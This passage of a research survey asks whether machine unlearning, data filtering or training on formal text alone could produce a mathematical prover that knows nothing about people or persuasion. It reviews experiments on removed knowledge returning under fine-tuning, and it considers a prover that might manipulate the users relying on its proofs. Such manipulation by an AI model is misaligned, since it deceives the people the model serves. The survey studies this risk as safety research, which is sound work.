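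The physics result is less encouraging than it looks for a developer who wants a formal-only reasoner. Mathematics survived, but Zephyr had scored less than ten points above chance in it to begin with, so the model had little to lose. Li and colleagues had also left most equations and exercises out of the textbook passages, so the training had little mathematics to suppress.

The law result also shows that, with a whole discipline, someone has to decide where the subject ends before anyone can judge whether the unlearning was precise. Li and colleagues counted the loss of jurisprudence, the theory of law, as damage because they had put it on the list of things to keep. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of law might want jurisprudence removed too.

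They didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the three disciplines back, but when they ran that test on a related model with cybersecurity removed, the knowledge returned. The best relearning evidence for subjects this broad is still Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment, in which most of the knowledge came back.

### A whole skill

Skills are harder to list than facts, so researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that a skill uses. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed programming by deleting neurons. They gave each neuron a score:

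score = average size of its activation on code ÷ average size of its activation on general text

A neuron that is active on code and inactive on other text gets a high score. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in the MLP layers, recalculated the scores and repeated the process.

In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, cutting next-token prediction accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping ordinary text.

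They also tried the reverse, removing general text and keeping code, which is roughly what building a model that only reasons formally would require. Again the model lost more of its ability on the text they were trying to remove, here general text, than on code. But these models were small and old, and predicting the next token of a program is much easier than writing a correct program.

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the same pruning approach could remove a model's ability to manipulate people. They concede that it works only when a dataset neatly captures the skill, which is easy for code but difficult for manipulation. They didn't test relearning because of the cost. They also don't know whether pruning removed the model's grasp of programming or only its ability to handle text that looks like a program.

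*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) reports cleaner results for arithmetic word problems, Python and seven human languages. The better of its methods, *Key Space Detection*, records a layer's activations on examples of the skill and draws a box around them. When the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the software stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." Performance on most of the targeted skills dropped by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and MMLU dropped by less than 10%.

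This method adds a check but leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the check, so there is nothing to relearn. The experiment is more useful as evidence about how models represent skills. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box could hold every maths question in the set and still contain no Python questions. That shows the model represents the two kinds of question differently, but not that it uses different weights for them.

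Lee and colleagues' removal of Korean and of multiplication is still the most demanding relearning test on a skill.

### When knowledge shares the same machinery

Unlearning law also damaged the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, and Python was hard to separate from other code. The usual explanation is *entanglement*: the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep rely on the same internal structure. Until recently, researchers had tested this only by changing the forget set or the unlearning method, so they couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the model itself.

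Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied only the model. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, using selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. They used masking only to make biology more or less separate from everything else, and didn't delete the reserved part of the network afterwards. Three measures of the models' activations confirmed that masking had changed how separate biology was.

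They then unlearned biology from all six models with three ordinary methods: a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and Siddiqui and colleagues' method, which moves the weights as far as possible from their starting point. They compared the damage to other subjects once each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With gradient ascent and RMU, the damage was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, it was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, which was within the margin of error.

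Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed the models in other ways too, but this is still the best evidence that entanglement causes some of the collateral damage. It doesn't address relearning, and developers can't retroactively separate the knowledge in an ordinary pretrained model.

Entanglement also affects which facts survive. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), Shah, Hu and Le used facts about Harry Potter and about US senators, and drew a network for each that linked people and things mentioned together. They scored each question by adding up the names in it:

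score = sum of 0.85ʰ over the names in the question

Here h is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A central figure adds 1 to the score, and someone two links away adds about 0.72.

Before unlearning, models did better on questions with higher scores, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33 after unlearning with the method Eldan and Russinovich used on Harry Potter, which teaches generic answers. They became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers. Shah and colleagues think the first method covers up well-connected facts without breaking the connections, while gradient ascent does the most damage to weights that many facts share.

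To test this, they reworded questions to include more or fewer names without changing their meaning. Adding names raised correct answers from 11% to 69% after the first method and lowered them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent, as their account predicts. But the extra names may simply be extra clues. Also, before any rewording, the model trained with gradient ascent answered more of the high-scoring questions correctly than the low-scoring ones (37% against 13%), although the negative correlation implies the opposite.

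A correlation of −0.25 is also weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. Still, well-connected knowledge may not always survive, since its survival seems to depend on the method.

### Is a wider subject harder to remove?

The table puts the experiments in order of width.

| Target | What researchers removed | Damage elsewhere | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | A family relationship and the facts that imply it (Wu and colleagues) | At least 23% of other facts lost at a recall of 0.8 | Not tested |
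| One event | The Challenger disaster and three similar topics (Peleg and colleagues) | Closest questions fell from 44% to between 17% and 39% | Tested with retained questions only |
| One hazardous subject | Biology and cybersecurity (Li and colleagues) | Virology fell from 52% to 23% | Cybersecurity returned |
| One discipline | Law (Li and colleagues) | Jurisprudence fell from 71% to 32% | Not tested for law; most knowledge returned in Deeb and Roger's test of other subjects |
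| One skill | Programming (Pochinkov and Schoots) | General text fell by 20% when code fell by 80% | Not tested |

The damage doesn't grow steadily from the top row to the bottom, but the rows aren't really comparable because their results come from different models, methods and measures. Nobody has used the same model and method while widening the target from a fact to a discipline to a skill.

Researchers have measured the effect of widening the subject only over small ranges. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model's general usefulness suffered noticeably more when the set of facts to be forgotten grew from 50 to 100. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that increasing the share of data to forget from 5% to 20% always made forgetting more thorough but also reduced usefulness somewhat. The larger model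 handled the increase better. Extending these trends to everything a model has learned about people is a guess, since that is vastly more than 100 facts.

The trend could plausibly even reverse, because a wide target includes many of its own supporting facts. Camila's child is hard to delete because the rest of her family stays in the model, but if the whole family is deleted, nothing is left to deduce the child from. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* contains a hint of this. With the larger forget set, the difference between forgetting the listed facts and losing the knowledge that supported them was smaller, because unlearning had also removed more of that knowledge.

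Most of the damage from deleting a subject falls on closely related subjects, and a wide target already includes many of them. A developer who wants to delete all of law, for example, would not need to preserve jurisprudence. This would help explain why Pochinkov and Schoots found code easier to separate from ordinary text than Python from other code, even though code is the wider target. Lee and colleagues likewise had less trouble separating Korean from English than multiplication from addition.

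On this view, a clear boundary matters more than size. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that standard methods work when the target is isolated from a model's general abilities, but erase too much when harmful and harmless uses draw on the same knowledge. Code and Korean have clear boundaries because they look different from English prose on the page, whereas most writing that reveals how people think is English prose.

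Wide subjects also tend to appear more often in pretraining text, which would make them harder to unlearn even if their boundaries were clear. A rare fact about a virus may appear in a few dozen papers, whereas flattery, fear and wounded pride appear in a large share of the text a model is trained on. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones in models of every size tested. Larger models were also better at suppressing the answer to a direct question while keeping the same information available when writing a biography.

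## Does reasoning survive the removal of world knowledge?

Deleting all of a model's knowledge about people would achieve little if the model could no longer write proofs. Karpathy's "cognitive core" and the formal-only reasoner both depend on a model being able to reason without most of the facts it has learned. A developer who deletes knowledge from a finished model needs to know whether the model's reasoning still relies on those facts. Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining carries a further risk, because a model might need facts to learn how to reason, even if it could do without them later.

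### Removing what few texts use

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, have produced the best evidence that reasoning is separable from memory. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited OLMo-2 7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They relied on *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move a small distance s in some direction:

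rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × s²

For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in the weight directions that store it, because a slight change along them stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. But those directions matter for hardly any other text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one text in a million and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their averages over the million texts are 0.001 and 1. A low average therefore indicates a direction that matters for very few texts.

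Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* breaks the method into four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of its training text, and record the activations entering each chosen weight matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Estimate the average curvature from these records, using K-FAC (the approximation that K-FADE also uses).
3. Split each matrix into components and rank them by curvature.
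4. Keep the highest-ranked components and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text and edited three of the model's 32 layers, keeping enough components to account for 60% of the total curvature. The edit needs no forget set, although they chose the layers and the threshold using some passages the model had memorised.

The table shows some of the results. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, with up to ten options per question.

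| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logic puzzles about the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
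| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| MMLU-Pro computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| MMLU-Pro psychology | 42.7% | 43.7% |

Across the main tests, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source to read. It kept 74–86% on facts from memory and only 66–74% on mathematics.

This is encouraging for Karpathy's proposal but much less so for a formal-only reasoner, because the psychology score didn't fall and accuracy at spotting sarcasm fell only from 76.4% to 74.7%. The edit removes whatever is needed for only a few texts, and many texts require some understanding of people. A model reduced to a reasoning core this way could therefore still know how to flatter someone. Merullo and colleagues saw a similar pattern among facts. Common ones, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived, while accuracy on which person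 runs which company fell by 78%.

The logic results also need some care because the tests check only the final answer, which a model can get right by accident. Merullo and colleagues give one example of improved reasoning, in which the edited model evaluates "False or not (True) and False". The model wrongly decides that "False or not (True)" is true, a step that a proof checker would have rejected. It then combines this with "False" and still reaches the correct answer.

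### What would a prover lose with its arithmetic?

The edit can damage a model's arithmetic, which is a problem if the model is meant for mathematics. In one word problem about the sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorised its sums or whether exact calculation depends on narrow, specialised weights that the edit happened to remove.

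Bad addition may not matter much for a model that writes Lean, because Lean can do the sums itself and will reject a proof that relies on a wrong one. I would worry more about losing other kinds of exact knowledge.

Proofs in Lean cite earlier theorems by their exact names and conditions, and many of those theorems are obscure, so an edit that removes rarely used facts could remove the model's knowledge of them too. Letting the model search a library of theorems should help, since the edited model remained good at using a source it could read. Searching that library is also much safer than searching the internet, because it contains no material on subjects such as psychology.

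The fall on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, from 23.4% to 15.8%, is harder to dismiss. Guessing earns about 10%, so the model lost more than half of its margin over guessing. Goodfire attributes the losses on maths tests largely to arithmetic errors, but lists advanced mathematics as an open question. None of the tests required the model to write a formal proof.

Goodfire also suggests retraining useful abilities such as arithmetic after the edit. This is ordinary benign fine-tuning, which has revived hidden knowledge in many other experiments. Merullo and colleagues did not test for relearning. They do not claim to have fully removed memories, and they expect memorised text would tend to resurface after further training.

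### Fifteen facts and two word problems

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, aim more directly at what they call a "pure neural logic core". They argue that storing facts takes capacity a model could use for reasoning, so forgetting facts should improve its reasoning.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, by making it forget which countries 15 cities are in. During training, a probe predicts the fact from the activations at layer 20, and the model's weights change to make the probe fail. Other loss terms penalise the right answer when the prompt doesn't contain it, reward the right answer when the prompt does, and keep the model's general output close to the original.

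The model's recall of the 15 facts fell from 100% to zero, but it still answered every question correctly when the prompt supplied the fact. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 options. Training the model only to use supplied facts left its recall at 95%, so the rest of the method caused the forgetting.

Peng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why reasoning should survive. If g₁ is the gradient for recalling facts and g₂ is the gradient for reasoning, a small step along g₁ changes the reasoning loss by an amount whose size is roughly:

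step size × ‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖ × |cos(angle between g₁ and g₂)|

When the gradients are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the step does almost no harm. The measured cosine was about 0.11, but it was between the gradients for recalling a fact and for reading it from the prompt. No gradient for mathematical reasoning was measured. The formula also covers only one small step, whereas training takes many.

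Peng and colleagues' evidence of better reasoning is two word problems from GSM8K. The unlearned model set out its work in numbered steps, which they interpret as a shift towards logic, though they concede that the steps might be a side effect of the term that keeps the output close to the original. They give no accuracy score, and both printed solutions break off before the final answer. The original model had solved both problems correctly.

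The experiment didn't include a relearning test either. The probe result can't replace one, because probes also fail to find knowledge removed with RMU, yet a little fine-tuning brings it back. The experiment shows that a small model can be made to stop stating 15 facts, which earlier unlearning methods had already achieved on a larger scale.

### Learning a hard task from its parts

Training a narrow model from scratch would avoid hidden knowledge, but the model might never learn the skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with a task based on *parity*, or whether a count is odd or even.

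Suppose a network receives nine digits in three groups, 101, 110 and 100, and three switches control which groups count. The network has to output whether the number of 1s in those groups is odd or even. If only the first switch is on, the answer is "even", because the first group contains two 1s. If all three are on, the answer is "odd", because the groups contain five 1s in total. The network has to learn from examples which digits belong to which group.

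In the main experiment, the input had 64 digits and there were four groups of four. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of five tasks: one for each group, and a composite task that combines all four. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the composite task, although only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were composite. When trained on the composite task alone, none of the 40 networks learned it.

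Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that can already solve the single-group tasks only has to combine four answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. The easy tasks in their mixture were parts of the hard one, so the result is a good reason to include easy mathematics when training a prover, but no reason to include novels unless writing proofs builds on something that novels teach.

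Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks reasoning might build on concrete knowledge. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, he argues that people learn ways of reasoning from particular examples and can apply them generally only after a lot of practice. For instance, a detective who rules out suspects one by one is using the same method as a mathematician who proves a theorem by cases. If models learn the same way, the examples may be "load-bearing", so that removing them also removes the technique. Goedecke also cites Anthropic research in which larger models had more abstract concepts than smaller ones, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to fit good reasoning into a tiny core.

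Merullo and colleagues' results don't refute this, because their model had already learned from all those examples before the edit. Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments come closer to refuting it, since their models never learned much medicine and lost little else. But medicine is only one subject, and a model can learn to reason from text about many others. It could also learn proof by cases from a library of formal proofs, which contains many examples that don't involve people. Goedecke offers an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show that the examples have to be about people.

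### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Michaud and colleagues also tried to extract one skill from a network that had learned several. They trained small networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. They could often still recover some of the other family with a little more training, so the two families had shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied between training runs.

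They got better results by first training on the wanted tasks with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over neurons of the size of each neuron's weights

This training pushes the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero and concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons. Afterwards, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the wanted tasks, and they could no longer recover the unwanted ones. The sharing of neurons between tasks is an obstacle that training can sometimes remove, at least in a tiny network.

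They then tried to turn Llama 3.2 1B into a specialist in Python. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting Python code and deleted those that contributed least. The loss rose quickly, but some further training on Python brought it back down. Deleting neurons at random worked about as well after the same training, so they had not identified a distinct set of Python neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots did find neurons that were unusually active on code, but they measured the damage from deleting them without retraining the model afterward.

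For a given amount of training data, pruning the general model produced a better small Python model than distillation or training from scratch. But pruning keeps part of the old network, where knowledge the developer wants removed may be hidden. Distillation into a fresh network, by contrast, slowed relearning in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Michaud and colleagues tested their language models only on Python, so they don't know what else the pruned models could still do.

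They end by asking what general ability consists of. If a model is made up of many separate mechanisms for different tasks, a developer should be able to copy the relevant ones into a narrow model, but if it relies on one method for everything, a narrow model may never be as good as a general one.

### Which models wrote the machine-checked proofs?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the strongest specialised prover of 2024. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate DeepMind system for geometry solved a fourth. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on about 80 million mathematical statements in formal code. The model attempts proofs, and training reinforces the ones that the proof checker accepts. AlphaProof also generates variations on a problem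 and learns from those.

But AlphaProof depended on a general model, because DeepMind used Gemini to translate its material from ordinary mathematics into Lean (Monitor, *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze*). AlphaProof was also slow, partly because it had to prove any known theorem that Lean's library lacked.

In 2025, DeepMind's general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, solved five of the six olympiad problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI solved the same number with a model it described as general-purpose. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Even provers that write formal code often start as general models, and Michaud and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as an example.

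The landmark machine-checked proofs of 2026 came from Anthropic's Claude and from OpenAI's models, not from systems trained mainly on formal mathematics. They also relied on more than the model:

- **Fermat's Last Theorem.** Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of a theorem that mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. It used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, which lets many agents work in parallel. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.
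- **The Navier–Stokes problem.** About 10,000 agents worked together to show that the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and that they exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving it. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** The mathematician Levent Alpöge directed an internal version of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that they built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting.

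These systems used ordinary language to read earlier work, divide up tasks and take advice, but that doesn't show that a prover has to. Both companies sell general models, so they had good reason to use and improve those instead of building a prover without general knowledge. They also don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to tell how much the general text contributed.

A formal-only reasoner is better suited to the finished Riemann proof than to the work that led to it. The proof's 17 million lines of code depend directly only on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so the checkers could compare it with the proof's statement by computer. A general model could perhaps plan such a proof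 and leave a formal-only reasoner to fill in the steps, but users would still be dealing with a general model.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind these proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, mathematical skill can grow without equal skill in human affairs. This wouldn't show that it can survive without world knowledge, because the model would still have been trained on a great deal of text about weddings.

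### Training on formal text alone

The surest way to keep knowledge of people out of a prover would be to train it only on formal mathematics. The main difficulty is that people have written very little of it. Claude's Fermat proof has 13 million lines, which DAPLab says is more than five times the size of Mathlib, so Mathlib has fewer than 2.6 million. At roughly 15 tokens per line, that is less than 40 million tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

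AI is quickly adding to the supply. The Fermat and Riemann proofs together contain 30 million lines, more than ten times as many as Mathlib. But all three total only about half a billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Glarou and Jaggi used, that is enough to train a model with about 25 million parameters, whereas AlphaProof has billions. Ordinary program code would provide far more text, but it's full of comments, messages and web pages written for people.

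Reinforcement learning could make up much of the shortage, because a proof checker can verify any number of attempted proofs without human text. A model could start with easy theorems and use them to prove harder ones, much as Michaud and colleagues' networks learned the composite task from its parts. The model would still need a good supply of problems. AlphaProof got its problems from a model trained on ordinary mathematical writing, but the prover itself wouldn't have to be trained on any.

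A direct test would train two provers of the same size on the same formal problems, with the same amount of reinforcement learning, but give only one of them ordinary pretraining first. If the prover without pretraining eventually matched the other, world knowledge would only have sped up learning. If it stopped improving on harder theorems however long it trained, Goedecke's worry would look much more serious.

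## Could knowledge of people, persuasion and society be deleted wholesale?

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes a language model's general knowledge of persuasion, psychology or society and then tests whether fine-tuning restores it. For now, any answer has to be inferred from narrower experiments and from measurements of training text.

### The nearest experiments

The closest experiment concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. Psychologists test it with stories about mistaken beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. Anyone with theory of mind will predict that Sam expects chocolate.

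Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that such predictions depend on. They estimated how much changing each weight would raise a model's loss on these stories, and selected the weights with the largest effect. They excluded any that also mattered a lot for ordinary web text, and replaced the remaining selected weights with the average value of the other weights in the same matrix. This changed at most one weight in 20,000. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the stories fell from 66.9% to 43.4%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Changing weights at random had no such effect.

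The edit damaged social reasoning, but it also made the models worse at copying out a passage they had just read, and most of them lost accuracy on MMLU. Wu, Guo and colleagues trace the damage to the mechanism that tracks each word's position in a text.

The scores on individual stories also suggest a reading problem. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B got better at predicting mistaken beliefs about a container's contents, from 87.5% to 96%, while its accuracy fell from 41% to 17% on stories in which the container is open. It could still predict that people would be wrong, but it had become worse at using the details that show when they aren't. The experiment included no retraining, so it doesn't show whether the lost ability would return.

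*Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) tries to stop models from reproducing particular narratives, a wider target than isolated facts. It counts a refusal to answer as a failure and checks whether the effect extends beyond reworded questions. Existing unlearning methods could reduce how often a model repeated a narrative, at least at selected points in training. But a model that stops repeating one narrative may still know what makes a narrative convincing.

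### How much of the web is about people?

A developer who wants to remove knowledge of people first has to decide which text contains it. Skladany would ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, which is fairly small and easy to recognise. But the habits these fields study also appear in text wherever people argue, sell things or describe their feelings, so a thorough forget set would have to be much larger.

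*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics, which can be used to estimate how much web text concerns people and society. Nine topics, totaling about 49% of the text, are mainly about people and their institutions: entertainment (8.1%), politics (7.9%), finance and business (7.5%), education and jobs (5.5%), literature (4.9%), social life (4.8%), religion (4.8%), crime and law (3.1%) and history (about 2.3%). Science, software, hardware and industry make up about 13%.

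Figures for 100,000 web documents in the *OBELICS* (2023) dataset are broadly similar where the topics overlap, with politics at 6.4% and justice and family at 5.2% each.

The true share is probably higher than 49%, because each page gets only one topic. A blog post about repairing a car counts as transportation even if half of it describes the author's quarrel with a mechanic. Wettig and colleagues also sorted the same text by format. Personal blogs make up 22.9%, product pages 11.5% and comment sections 8.3%, for a total of 42.7%. People write most of this to express themselves, sell something or argue. Topic and format are nearly independent, so the share of text that has either a people-centred topic or one of these three formats is roughly:

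1 − (1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.427) = 0.71

Choosing the topics and formats takes judgement, but any reasonable choice gives a far larger forget set than hazardous biology does. EleutherAI's biology filters removed less than a tenth of the documents.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text, half of it about people, and a filter that catches 98% of that half. The filter would miss:

10 trillion × 0.5 × 0.02 = 100 billion tokens

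A filter this good would be hard to build. Wettig and colleagues had a large language model label pages by topic, then trained a small classifier to copy its labels. The classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of the pages where the large model was confident. Even the large model gave the same label only 98% of the time when they shuffled the options and examples in its instructions. Some of these disagreements would be harmless here, such as confusing politics with law. But the test left out the 14% of pages on which the large model was less confident, and those are probably the hardest to filter.

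The missed 100 billion tokens would be about five times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi used to pretrain their largest models, and over 300 times as much as EleutherAI used to try to restore the biology its filters had removed. The filter could still help, because the missed text would make up only about 2% of what remained, scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects. In a fine-tuning attack, most of the text is about the missing subject, and no later training undoes the changes to the weights.

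A filter is most likely to miss pages that mention people in passing, and a model may learn less per token from these than from a novel or a sales manual. Rathi and Radford's imperfect filter still worked well for medicine, though they warned that this might not hold for much larger models. Nobody has measured how much a model would learn about people from 100 billion scattered tokens.

Filters for social text can also remove useful material while missing some of what they target. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a study of filters for toxic language. These filters could cut important parts of American civil rights rulings, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, which led to school desegregation. They could also remove toxic content from short texts but leave it in longer ones.

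A developer who only wants a prover could choose what to keep instead of what to remove, as Casper suggested with his whitelist, and so would not have to recognise every page about people. Science, technology and software development make up about 6% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. At that share, 10 trillion tokens of web text would include around 600 billion on these topics, slightly more than EleutherAI used for each of its models. This text would still teach a model something about people, because scientists and programmers also flatter, complain and argue in print.

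### Facts, skills and traces

Deleting a model's social knowledge would mean removing facts, skills and indirect traces of people, which call for different methods. For example, a model might know that Marrowby's residents trust strangers in green scarves. It might also know how to bring up the scarf without arousing suspicion. Even if it has never read about Marrowby, the code and proofs it was trained on contain traces of the people who wrote them. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on broad social knowledge.

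| Target | Example | Methods that might reach it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people | Whom the residents of Marrowby trust | Data filtering, or a database with deletable entries | General facts appear in many texts, and a model can infer them from others |
| Skill at influencing people | When and how to mention the scarf | Token filtering or gradient routing from the start of pretraining, or distillation from an unlearned model | Almost any conversation teaches some of the skill, so the text is hard to label |
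| Traces of human aims and habits | A code comment apologising for a rushed fix | Training only on formal text, without comments or meaningful names | People still chose which theorems to prove |

The largest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that removing a model's knowledge of psychology would not remove most of its skill at persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to take a particular position. The researchers measured how far participants' agreement with that position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people whom no model had tried to persuade.

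Models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, while models told to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Two strategies that draw more on psychology did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking people about their experiences and listening to the answers). Giving a model personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points.

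Banning books on psychology would therefore leave a model with its most effective method of persuasion. Removing facts about politics and society should weaken the model more, but a prover would still know many facts about mathematics. When told to use evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and a prover could similarly overwhelm a reviewer with claims about a proof. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that settings that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A proof checker would not catch false claims in a proof's comments, because it ignores comments.

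These conversations were about politics and averaged nine minutes. Psychology may matter more to a model that deals with the same person for months or tries to exploit a particular weakness.

The harmful part of the skill is also hard to separate from the useful part. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion is open about its goals and respects the person's autonomy. A good explanation of a proof is rational persuasion, but it can look much like a misleading explanation. The difference may lie in what the writer knows and intends, which a classifier can't detect from the text.

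Traces of people are the hardest to remove but probably the least dangerous. Software can delete comments and replace names with numbers in formal proofs without changing what a proof checker accepts. The remaining text would still show which theorems mathematicians cared about and how they liked to break long arguments into steps. A model might infer that limited beings with particular interests produced its training data, but it's hard to see how it could learn to flatter them.

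### How the knowledge could return

**Stolen or released weights.** Someone with the weights could make a prover manipulative by training it on novels, advertisements and conversations, but it would be easier to start with a model that anyone can download. Hackenburg and colleagues made one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine without changing its weights.

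A thief who wants to manipulate the public therefore has easier options than retraining a prover to understand people. A thief who also wants the prover's mathematical ability could connect it to an ordinary chatbot. Hazardous biology is different because the main fear there is that outsiders will restore the deleted knowledge and use it. The particular danger of a prover that understands people is that it might manipulate the users who rely on its proofs, and those users have no reason to restore the knowledge.

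Accidental relearning during the developer's own later training may therefore be a bigger concern than a deliberate attack. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small chat model on harmless persuasive text made it more likely to try to persuade people without being asked. This happened in most of the categories tested, including harmful topics.

That model already knew how to persuade, so the result shows a change in inclination, not the return of deleted knowledge. Inclination and ability don't always change together. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, the models did not become significantly more persuasive.

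A developer could lower the risk by basing all later training on the proof checker's result, which depends only on whether a proof is valid. User ratings would be worse, because a model trained on them learns what people like to read.

**Information in prompts.** Like EleutherAI's filtered models, a prover could use knowledge it lacks if someone puts it in the prompt. Even a request in ordinary English can reveal how much the user understands, what they are worried about and whether they are in a hurry. The developer could have the prover accept only formal statements, with a person or a separate program translating ordinary requests. This would give the prover much less information about its users, but it would be less convenient, and a translation error could lead to a proof of the wrong theorem.

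A model could infer deleted knowledge from the data that remains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training set excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but included personal photographs in which he appeared, and the model can still draw something that closely resembles him. Scientific papers and program code could likewise teach a model about people indirectly.

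If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't fine-tune the model unless they steal them or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. The developer also controls later training and the format of prompts. Inference is harder to control because it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

Keeping the weights private also makes hidden knowledge less dangerous. If a prover receives only formal statements and returns only proofs, ordinary unlearning might suppress its knowledge of people well enough, even though fine-tuning could restore it. But the developer would have to retest the model after every update, since even training on maths problems can bring back hidden knowledge.

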